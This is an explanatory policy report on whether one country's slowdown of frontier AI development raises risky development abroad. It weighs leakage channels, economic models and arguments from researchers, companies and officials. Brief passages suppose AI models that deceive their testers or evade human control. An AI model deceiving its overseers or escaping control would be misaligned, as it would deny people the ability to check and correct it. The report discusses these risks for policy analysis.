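# AI development leakage: whether a national slowdown shifts the risk to less-regulated countries

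## What leakage means and how it could occur in AI

AI development leakage is an increase in risky AI development abroad caused by a restriction at home. Suppose a government, fearing a catastrophe, bans companies on its territory from training AI models larger than those already in use. One company cancels a planned model, and some of its largest customers sign contracts with a foreign developer instead. Their money lets the foreign developer train a model of the same size, which it could not have afforded before. A model of the size the government banned is still trained, but under the other country's safety rules.

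When a measure meant to reduce one risk creates or increases another, scholars of regulation call the second a countervailing risk. For example, a ban on one pesticide can lead farmers to spray a more toxic one. Leakage is a countervailing risk that arises in another country. The term "leakage" comes from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country may push steel or cement production, with its emissions, into a country without the tax.

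The leakage rate is the increase abroad divided by the reduction at home, as a percentage. If a restriction cuts risky development at home by 100 units and development abroad rises by 20 units as a result, the leakage rate is 20 percent and the world total falls by 80 units. At 100 percent, the restriction changes only where the work happens. The rate can exceed 100 percent if, for example, a foreign government responds with a programme larger than the one the restriction stopped. It can also fall below zero, which is called negative leakage. If the same cut leads to 10 fewer units abroad, the rate is minus 10 percent and the world total falls by 110 units. Estimates of carbon leakage under the Kyoto Protocol ranged from 5 to 20 percent.

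A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so emissions at home and abroad can be added together. AI development has no equivalent unit. One could count the computing power used in large training runs or the number of models above some level of ability, and the two counts could give different leakage rates for the same policy. A unit of development may also carry more risk abroad than at home, which a cost-benefit analysis has to allow for separately.

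### Frontier AI and the ways to slow it

This report concerns the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) tied the definition more closely to danger, limiting it to highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They conceded that nobody can reliably tell before training which models will have such abilities. One stand-in they discussed is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, with 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as an example of a threshold for training. A regulator can check a planned training run against that number in advance. But algorithms improve, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model each year, and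 a fixed threshold gradually becomes less useful.

Proposals to slow frontier AI range from mild to drastic, and the more drastic ones could cause more leakage. Disclosure rules, which require a company to report its training runs, safety tests or accidents, hardly slow anyone, so they cause little leakage. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, observed that the United States could make incident reporting easier and clarify companies' liability without slowing its own progress. Rules that only require what the leading companies already do also cause little leakage, though Stein-Perlman noted that they add little safety.

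A delay makes a company wait a set time before it trains a model, releases it or uses it in its own research. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, recently put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to build the next one.

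Compute caps go further by limiting how much processing power a developer may use for a model or for research. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes two designs that Amodei proposed for American law. One limits the compute that companies use to raise capabilities. The other, which he prefers, bans training or deploying models above a capability threshold without matching safeguards. A full pause, the strictest option, stops all frontier training.

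Pacing is the usual name for deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, but that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they are. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more precisely as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability.

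Leakage also requires that a slowdown leave out some of the world's capable developers, since a pause that binds all of them leaves nobody to take up the work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took that reason to concern a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone, without China, and asked Amodei whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

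### Four channels

Relocation means that the same developer moves its training, chips, staff or legal seat to another country. If a cap rules out a planned model at home, the developer compares the model's value with the cost of leaving. If leaving is worth it, the developer looks for a country with chips, electricity and a permissive law. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the companies that rent out computing power, mentions that a business can relocate outright or stay where it is and move only its workloads to a data center under weaker rules. Moving workloads is quicker and avoids a law that covers only machines on national soil, but not one that binds the company wherever it computes.

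Relocation can also happen slowly, without any existing operations moving. Umweltbundesamt's *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (2025), a German government report on emissions, counts both short-term shifts of operations and long-term shifts of investment as leakage. An AI company could likewise keep all its current data centers and build the next one in another country. Gulf states already use energy and capital to attract developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, although almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

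In displacement, the restricted developer stays in its country but loses customers, capital or researchers to rivals abroad, who grow as a result. In the opening case, no better model appeared, so buyers went elsewhere and their money paid for a training run. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the danger for a single company, which could pause and lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. The paper extends the point to countries.

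The last step of displacement, in which a foreign developer turns new revenue into additional frontier training, is the doubtful one. This is easy for a developer that is short of money but not for one that is short of chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of restraint between two AI powers, points out that serving customers and training stronger models compete for the same chips. If a foreign developer cannot buy more chips, a rush of new customers might even leave it with less compute for research, at least for a time. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic regards access to advanced chips as the critical bottleneck in that competition.

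Unlike displacement, which needs only a market, a strategic response requires a rival government or firm to decide to change its plans after the leader announces a slowdown. A government might fund a larger programme to try to overtake the leader, or loosen its own rules to attract developers. Countries and companies can use regulation in this way to protect their interests, a possibility that Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, considers neglected. But a government that was racing mainly because it feared the leader may relax when the leader slows, and one that takes the slowdown as evidence of real danger may impose its own limits. Stein-Perlman thought it very unlikely that China would voluntarily follow American rules, but left open whether those rules would make China more or less inclined to join an international agreement.

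The remaining channel runs through copying, and it normally lowers development abroad. A follower saves much of the cost of progress by copying, learning from or buying what the leader has already proven, a practice called fast following. It reads the leader's published research, hires people who know which experiments failed, or trains its own model on the outputs of the leader's, which is known as distillation. When the leader slows, it produces fewer new advances, the follower has less to copy, and the follower has to find more by itself. Gan puts this into an equation, which in words is:

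*follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)*

The second term stands for diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 0.106 in Gan's example. The follower starts six months behind and draws 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the gap narrows, and once it has halved, the follower gains only half as much from diffusion as at the start. The equation includes no way for a halt to speed up the follower's own research, so in this model a halt can only slow the follower down, which is negative leakage. The 81 percent is calculated from assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how long it would need to catch up, not measured. The model also omits the other three channels, any of which could outweigh this one.

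Some restrictions directly limit what foreign developers can copy. Stein-Perlman noted that limits on publishing research or sharing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) would slow foreign progress in particular.

### What rivals would have done anyway

Leakage covers only the development abroad that the restriction causes. Foreign developers would have carried out many of their existing plans anyway, and that development is the baseline. Suppose that risky development abroad stands at 50 units and would have grown to 80 next year with no restriction anywhere. The home country cuts 100 units, and development abroad reaches 90. That is a rise of 40 units, but 30 of those would have come without the restriction. The leakage is therefore 10 units, and the leakage rate is 10 percent of the home country's cut. Counting the whole rise would wrongly put the rate at 40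 percent.

Much of what people fear from rivals would happen even without a slowdown. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close to the frontier partly through chip smuggling and the use of American compute in data centers in other countries. Both happened while American companies were developing AI at full speed, so they would count as leakage only to the extent that an American slowdown increased them.

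A national slowdown can be nearly useless even without leakage if the country has a small share of frontier development, because most of the risk comes from other countries. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that overly strict rules in the United Kingdom might deny its citizens the benefits of AI without significantly reducing global risk. This large baseline of foreign risk limits how much good a country can do by slowing down. Leakage offsets part of that good, and at a high enough rate it makes the policy a net harm.

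Leakage is hard to identify in practice because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction. If a strong Chinese model appeared six months into an American pause, its release date alone would not show whether the model came out sooner because of the pause.

### A shrinking lead

A country's lead is the number of months by which its best models are ahead of another country's. The lead can shrink without any leakage. For example, one country might be six months ahead of another while both advance at the same steady pace. If the leader stops for three months and the follower continues as before, the lead falls to three months, even though the follower has not trained more models, or trained them sooner, than it otherwise would have. If the follower made less progress during those months because it had less to copy, leakage was negative even though the lead shrank.

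In Gan's example, a follower is six months behind a leader that has halted. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it gains less from diffusion as the gap narrows. By then the lead is gone, but the follower is still less advanced than it would have been if the leader had kept going.

Reports that a rival is "catching up" during a slowdown are therefore poor evidence of leakage, though the shrinking lead may still matter. Anyone who shares Amodei's concern about authoritarian states cares who has the strongest models, whatever the total amount of development. A lead also gives a country time to be cautious. Stein-Perlman asked whether it would be better to save that time for later, when the models are more dangerous, and whether the United States would abandon its rules once it saw its lead shrinking.

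Global risk can also rise. In one of Gan's calculations, the leader accepts a monthly ceiling on risk while the follower races. The leader's probability of causing a catastrophe falls, but the global probability rises because the delay comes late, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. This result assumes that the follower learns half as much from its safety research as the leader does, and that the danger from both countries ends when the first of them reaches the final level of capability. If the leader takes longer to get there, the follower's less careful work goes on for longer.

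The value of a few months' lead is disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

### Three views

Some argue that a national slowdown makes the world less safe because it gives the advantage to rivals with weaker safeguards, a view expressed in the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Others consider the leakage argument overstated. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion would cost developers so little that a tenfold American advantage in compute would shrink only to about 9.8-fold. Still others, including Amodei, support a slowdown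 if it is no longer than the country's lead or if its rivals agree to slow down too.

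## The view that a national slowdown makes the world less safe

Many people who hold this view agree that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. They oppose a slowdown by one country because they expect it to make a catastrophe more likely, or to put the most powerful AI in worse hands. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers in other countries will carry on while the home country slows.
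2. Those developers can reach the frontier.
3. They are less careful than developers at home, or their governments would misuse what they build.
4. The extra time at home buys too little safety to make up for the added danger abroad.

The more dangerous development abroad is, the less leakage it takes for a slowdown to backfire. Suppose a country cuts 100 units of risky development and the leakage rate is 40 percent. If each unit abroad carries three times the risk of a unit at home, the 40 extra units abroad are as dangerous as 120 units at home, so global risk rises.

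Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a common intuition that China would continue at about the same speed until it took the lead, though the article disputes this.

### Research in laxer countries

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against pausing AI in a 2023 essay. She thought a worldwide pause was unlikely because each government could gain economic and military power by refusing to sign or cheating. She considered a pause in only some Western countries more realistic. In that case, she predicted, some developers would go underground and train their models remotely on computers in countries without a pause. The researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign developers, some of them without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would court AI investment to get ahead while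 they could.

All of this would add risky work abroad. The movement of researchers would also make that work more dangerous on average, because the less cautious would carry on elsewhere while the cautious stayed and obeyed the pause. Belrose based these predictions on how people and governments have behaved in the past, not on measurements of AI developers. She also assumed that capabilities outside the pause would keep improving at a "steady but somewhat reduced pace". If foreign progress slows overall, her case depends on the remaining work being much less careful, and on what happens when the pause ends.

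Belrose expected that as foreign developers caught up, political pressure would force governments to lift a pause quickly. Chips would have improved in the meantime. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, which amounts to a sixteenfold increase over ten years. Developers could use all of that increase at once when the pause ended, and AI capabilities might jump before anyone had time to find and correct dangerous behaviour. Belrose calls this a hardware overhang and attributes almost all the risk of losing control of AI to such jumps. However, the effect depends on a long pause, because at the same rate, six months of better chips would add only about 15 percent to the computing power a dollar buys.

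Belrose also doubted that a pause would improve safety much at home, because researchers make AI safer by testing ideas on real models, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. She cited the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and, in her judgement, their theoretical work achieved little. Those years are a poor guide to what a pause would do today, since researchers would have models far more capable than GPT-4. Still, some failures may appear only in stronger models, and extra time with weaker ones would not reveal them.

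### Using up the lead too early

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues that a unilateral slowdown now would make it harder to pause later, when a pause would do more good. This holds even if leakage is zero. A leader that is well ahead can stop to fix a safety problem without losing its place, but a slowdown now would narrow its lead before the most dangerous systems arrive. Shulman points out that the American and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from recklessly building AI that might overthrow them, but a government with a close foreign rival would need to be much more convinced of the danger before it did so.

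Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and pauses for six months, while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. China also slows slightly because it has less to copy, so it gains only five months, and the American lead falls to three. Two years later, an American company discovers that its newest model deceives its testers, and fixing the problem will take five months. The company could have finished that work and stayed ahead with an eight-month lead, but now it must either continue with an unsafe model or let a Chinese developer overtake it. Leakage is negative in this example, but the early pause made the later danger harder to handle.

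A critic put three other possibilities to Shulman: the second country might gain such a commanding lead that it had more slack than anyone before, it might pause too because it had less reason to hurry, or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman considered the first two possible but less likely. He accepted some truth in the third, but expected the gap to close anyway and the follower to lose most of its speed early, when this matters less. The first possibility is a difficulty for an argument that rests only on close races. The world might be safer if the new leader used its slack carefully, so Shulman's conclusion also depends on who that leader would be.

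Shulman does not oppose a coordinated slowdown. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, where he favours treaties to reduce arsenals but would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons at once and expose itself to extortion by Russia and China. He thinks small unilateral reductions can show good faith as long as a deterrent remains. Belrose opposes even a worldwide pause, arguing that institutions strong enough to enforce it could create a permanent tyranny.

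Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also reports support for acting together, from more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories said that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. It is uncertain whether AI fits that description, because if racing is likely to destroy the racer too, a country may do better to slow down even when its rival does not.

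### An accident abroad or an authoritarian lead

Some people worry that a careless foreign developer will lose control of its AI, or release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The harm could reach every country, whoever built the model. Others fear that an authoritarian government will have the best AI and use it to dominate its own people or other countries. They would worry even if foreign developers were extremely careful, because an AI that reliably obeys a repressive government is a better tool of repression.

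*Stop the AI Pause*, an essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, responds to an open letter calling for a six-month halt. It is mostly about the benefits of AI and the laws that already govern it, but it also argues that even a temporary limit would weaken liberal democracies against authoritarian China. Its example is the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and pressed ahead with its own programme. This is good evidence that a rival may secretly break an agreement, but weaker evidence of leakage, because it does not show that the Soviet programme grew as a result of restraint elsewhere.

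Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, combines both fears. Repressive governments have always needed many people to watch and punish the population, and the paper warns that AI could end that need. It also warns that a government could deploy new military capabilities within weeks. If a Chinese developer had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities on its own, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable system.

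The paper's argument about accidents resembles Shulman's. If Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products without adequate safety work, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese safety practice lags behind, and that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

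In its paper, Anthropic calls for the United States to export American AI, tighten controls on chips and act against distillation to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. None of these measures requires American developers to work faster. Anthropic also stresses that Chinese developers rely on American chips and models, which is a reason to doubt that they could reach the frontier as quickly on their own. The paper therefore supports keeping a lead but does not show that every slowdown would lose it.

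Influence can also come from wide use. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and Leavy argues that one way to win is to supply the one that everyone else builds on. He says that China already leads in this, with three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months, and that Amodei's plan would hold back American open models. This is a form of displacement, but wider use of a Chinese model does not necessarily mean more dangerous training in China.

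The fear of an accident and the fear of an authoritarian lead need different evidence. Someone who fears an accident must show that a slowdown causes more frontier development abroad, or less careful development, and that the added risk outweighs the safety gained at home. Whether the careless developer works in China or in a friendly democracy with weak rules doesn't matter. Someone who fears an authoritarian lead must show that the slowdown would let an authoritarian country pull ahead, and that a lead of that size would give it decisive power. Bauschard found little argument for this last claim. The total amount of development matters less to the case about an authoritarian lead.

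The fears can also lead to opposite policies. Sharing safety techniques with Chinese developers would reduce the risk of an accident but might make Chinese AI more reliable for military use. If an American company moved to an allied democracy with laxer rules, accidents might become more likely, but a democracy would still have the lead.

### OpenAI and the White House

Early in the Trump administration, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, warned in a submission on the government's AI plans that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American state laws. The term normally describes a company relocating to the place with the most convenient rules. OpenAI used it to describe displacement, in which state laws would burden American companies while Chinese rivals escaped them, because the laws are easier to enforce at home. The company asked for federal protection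 from state rules on the security of frontier models.

OpenAI has since changed its position considerably. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He endorsed four Californian bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support, and cited the recent jump in capabilities as the reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that by the end of November the company's leaders wanted developers to agree to limit how far AI surpasses human intelligence. OpenAI is still concerned about leakage, however, as Lehane did not want federal rules to drive innovation overseas.

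President Trump has been more consistent. In September 2026 he rejected calls to slow down, arguing that the United States could not risk losing its advantage over China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, said of China, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. This could mean that China would speed up, which would be leakage, or that it would continue as before and overtake the United States, which would not be leakage.

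Sacks also objects to milder measures. He calls a proposed body for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an article sympathetic to him, Sacks predicts that China will win because American regulators take years to approve aircraft and medicines. Approvals that took years would outlast the American lead, which Sacks put at six to nine months in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. A single wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes, would be shorter than that lead, though repeated waits could add up.

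When the Chinese developer Moonshot introduced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Sacks took its performance as support for what he calls "permissionless innovation", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A strong Chinese model is evidence that China can approach the frontier, but not that American rules helped it do so. Marcus argues in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap for other reasons. China's developers also caught up while under rules of their own, which took effect in 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

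Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that Sacks thinks Anthropic and OpenAI should slow their own work if their unreleased models are truly dangerous, but should not seek special regulatory treatment in return. This fits poorly with his warnings about China, because a voluntary slowdown by both companies would give Chinese developers the same opportunity to catch up as one required by law.

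### Facts and value judgements

It is a factual question whether foreign developers will continue, whether they can reach the frontier, how careful they are, and how much safety a month of delay adds. The answers are uncertain because they concern future events, but evidence can make particular answers more or less likely.

Weighing different disasters against each other requires a value judgement. Suppose two people agree that a slowdown would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point and raise the chance of lasting authoritarian rule over the world by five points. One considers extinction ten times as bad as authoritarian rule and supports the slowdown. The other considers it twice as bad and opposes the slowdown. More evidence about Chinese developers would not settle their disagreement unless it changed the percentages.

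Some people also set limits on what competition can justify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. The R Street essay warns that a pause would delay medical treatments and cheaper energy, which would be a loss even if the pause made the world safer.

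### Commercial interests

Several people who warn about China stand to gain from the policies they recommend. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". The article says that some advocates want government contracts or looser regulation, but that others have sincere and legitimate concerns.

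Supporters of a slowdown have interests too. The investor Michael Burry says slowing development protects established companies from competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, makes a similar point in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, although he believes many of the companies' safety views are genuine. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

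A financial motive is a good reason to distrust claims that only the speaker can verify, such as a company's own estimate of what a safety law would cost it. But it does not make the argument wrong. Outsiders can examine how many advanced chips China has, how its developers test their models and how far behind they are.

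## The view that the leakage argument is overstated

People who warn that safety rules would give China the lead in AI seldom estimate how much the rules would slow American development. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate this in late 2025. He wants the United States to stay ahead of China, but he concluded that the rules then under discussion would slow development too little to make much difference.

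### What testing and disclosure cost

Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposal for a federal law. All three focus on the largest developers. These companies would have to publish a safety policy and the rules they set for their models' behaviour, and could not punish whistleblowers. They would also have to test whether a model can attack critical infrastructure or help someone make a biological weapon, and tell the government if it can.

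Alexander based his estimate of testing costs on the yearly budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company because it pays higher salaries. He expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He guessed that the next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent.

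If training costs 2 percent more, the same budget buys slightly less of it. Alexander put American compute at ten times China's, so the advantage after regulation would be:

*10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8*

He thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is equivalent to a lead of one to two years. If multiplying compute by a given factor always takes the same time, the drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens that lead by three to six days.

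With a loss this small, even a very high leakage rate would do little harm. Suppose that safety rules cut development at home from 100 units to 98, that all the lost work reappears abroad, and that each unit there carries three times the risk. Leakage is 100 percent, and total risk rises from 100 to 104. But the rules also make the remaining 98 units safer, and if testing and disclosure lower their risk by a little over 4 percent, total risk falls below 100.

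Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on another blog, disputes Alexander's 1 percent estimate. It argues that Facebook's legal department, with about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, slows the company by far more than that share. Extra approvals delay the cycle of trying an idea and improving it, and ambitious young researchers may avoid a company with more compliance work. Alexander's figure does include some delay, because the people he consulted raised his first estimate tenfold to account for it. But it is a guess from a few unnamed employees, and a delay is hard to express as a share of a budget. A rule that cost no money but delayed a new model by two weeks would use more of the lead than his whole 2 percent.

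Alexander also considers the case in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and ten such rules accumulate. At 10 percent each, they would raise the cost of training to about 2.6 times the original. The tenfold advantage would shrink to slightly less than fourfold, which by his own conversion means a loss of five to ten months. He agrees that costs on this scale could change the outcome of a close race. He replies that selling advanced chips to China would set the United States back far more, and that some prominent opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, want to loosen the controls on those sales. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not reduce the loss from heavy regulation.

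### Waiting periods and bans

The laws whose costs Alexander estimated require companies to test and report. Some proposals from late 2026 would also make them wait. Amodei, who wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each day of waiting meant losing a day of progress, a single wait would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. Amodei called even Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial".

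The actual loss would probably be smaller. During Amodei's waiting period, researchers could continue working with older models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, which will recover some of the lost time. When one company waits, its American competitors can keep going. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Under a law that bound every American developer, competitors could not offset the delay this way.

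Anthropic's experience suggests that caution can set a company back by months. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Before its stock market listing, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. However, a late release mainly loses a company customers and revenue, and need not slow its internal research.

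Amodei's proposed law would also let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The burden of that power would depend on how often the regulator used it, so a percentage of training costs would measure it poorly.

Alexander accepts that stronger rules could change his conclusion. He imagined that rules strong enough to substantially slow American AI might arrive around the time China solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s, and agreed that the threat from China would then be a relevant objection. Such rules were proposed about a year after he wrote. His calculation is a good answer to people who invoke China against laws like SB 53, but it cannot justify a three-month wait or a cap on training.

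### Rules that might slow rivals

Alexander thinks it is too early to know whether safety rules would help or hurt the American position, partly because of security. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights. A spy who steals the weights gets a finished model without paying to train it, so better protection would leave foreign developers with less to build on. Safety advocates also want tags on chips that show governments where the chips are and how their owners use them. The tags would help monitor a future international pause and, in the meantime, make it harder to smuggle American chips to Chinese companies. Both measures would reduce risky development abroad, which is negative leakage.

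Writers disagree about how much security requirements would reduce leakage. Strange Loop Canon points out that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and doubts that theft explains Chinese progress. But in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson write that security at American AI companies is often too weak to keep out skilled state hackers, and that intruders have already stolen data from at least one of them. If so, a law that forced companies to improve their security could help a good deal, though a duty to report on security may achieve less than a duty to meet a standard. In any case, a government could require secure data centers and tracked chips without slowing anyone down. These are good provisions to put in a safety law, but they do not reduce the drawbacks of a slowdown itself.

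Alexander's other reasons are political. People in China are also debating whether their country can risk being cautious while it competes with the United States, and American restraint might strengthen those who favour safety. Arbel and Tokson describe how the reverse can happen, with each country treating the other's investment as a threat and investing more in response. If they are right, an American slowdown might put less pressure on China to hurry.

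But China might also see an opportunity. Alexander believes its leaders are content to stay one or two years behind in models and aim to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones, partly because most of them don't expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Strange Loop Canon argues that this view is too convenient. The Chinese government has often moved large amounts of capital quickly when it saw a strategic opening, and Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence.

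Alexander adds that modest rules now could prevent much harsher ones later. After an AI accident, a frightened government might overreact, as he thinks governments did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Strange Loop Canon instead treats aviation, and banking after 2008, as evidence that the apparatus a government builds to enforce sensible rules tends to expand. These views are compatible, because a light law could make a panic less likely and still become stricter over the years.

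### Deregulating to win

Alexander defends particular laws. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks the general idea that a country should give up safety rules in order to win. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this idea the Regulation Sacrifice. He argues that it makes sense only under three assumptions:

1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
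3. Reaching the frontier first brings more security than the missing safeguards take away.

Abiri cites test results to argue that a lead in AI does not last. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the answers of competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Yet the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure as China and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment. Abiri argues that leads shrink because costs fall quickly, companies publish their models and researchers change jobs. Reaching the level of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

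These scores may exaggerate the convergence. When two models approach the top of a test, the gap between them has to shrink, even if one is much better at harder problems. Amodei's estimate for late 2026 still gives American companies a lead of some months. A country can also stay ahead for years if it keeps making new advances, even if each one spreads within months.

Abiri notes that China's own regulation can be slow. Baidu had to wait about six months to release its Ernie Bot while regulators completed a security assessment. He also gives examples of regulators that became faster. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under its supervision, which cut their authorisation time by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms gave the regulator more resources and fixed deadlines.

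These examples suggest that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but they are weaker evidence that regulation is faster than no regulation. A 9.9-month review would use up most or all of the American lead that Amodei estimates. Abiri concedes that poor rules do real damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and many small banks stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

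Abiri's security argument covers several harms. In the near term, he expects a government without rules on labelling and disclosure to struggle against mass-produced propaganda. Within a few years, AI could help many more people make biological weapons unless governments require model testing and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Later, a developer in a hurry might lose control of a system it cannot recall.

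Some of these safeguards work regardless of who built the AI. A laboratory supplier that screens its orders can stop an attacker who used a Chinese model, but tests of American models cannot if an equally capable Chinese model is free to download. Abiri also accepts that giving up safeguards might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, for example in defence, but he doubts that it would because a rival would soon have the same capabilities.

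### When advances spread quickly

Abiri's evidence that advances spread quickly also partly undercuts the case for a slowdown. If a Chinese developer can match an American advance within months, American developers gain little by being reckless to get ahead, but they also have little time to be cautious before losing their lead. A six-month pause in the United States could end with Chinese models ahead.

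Arbel and Tokson reply that followers owe much of their speed to the leader. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. The company disclosed little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so the timing does not prove that it followed OpenAI. But if o1's release saved DeepSeek many failed experiments, this was fast following, which a slower leader would make harder. Once a follower catches up, its pace depends on its own researchers and chips.

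American companies can also copy Chinese ones. After R1 appeared, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. If China took the lead, American companies could catch up the same way. This makes a temporary loss of the lead less alarming to someone who fears lasting Chinese dominance. But rapid copying also gives dangerous capabilities to more developers, including careless ones, so it should not reassure someone who fears an accident.

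### A race without a finish line

A country that falls behind in AI can catch up only if the leader cannot shut it out. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of an AI race obscures this. The space race had a clear end when Americans landed on the Moon, but countries can keep improving military AI indefinitely, and new weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them. A country could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival, or by credibly threatening to destroy it. Arbel and Tokson want any politician who has this in mind to defend it openly.

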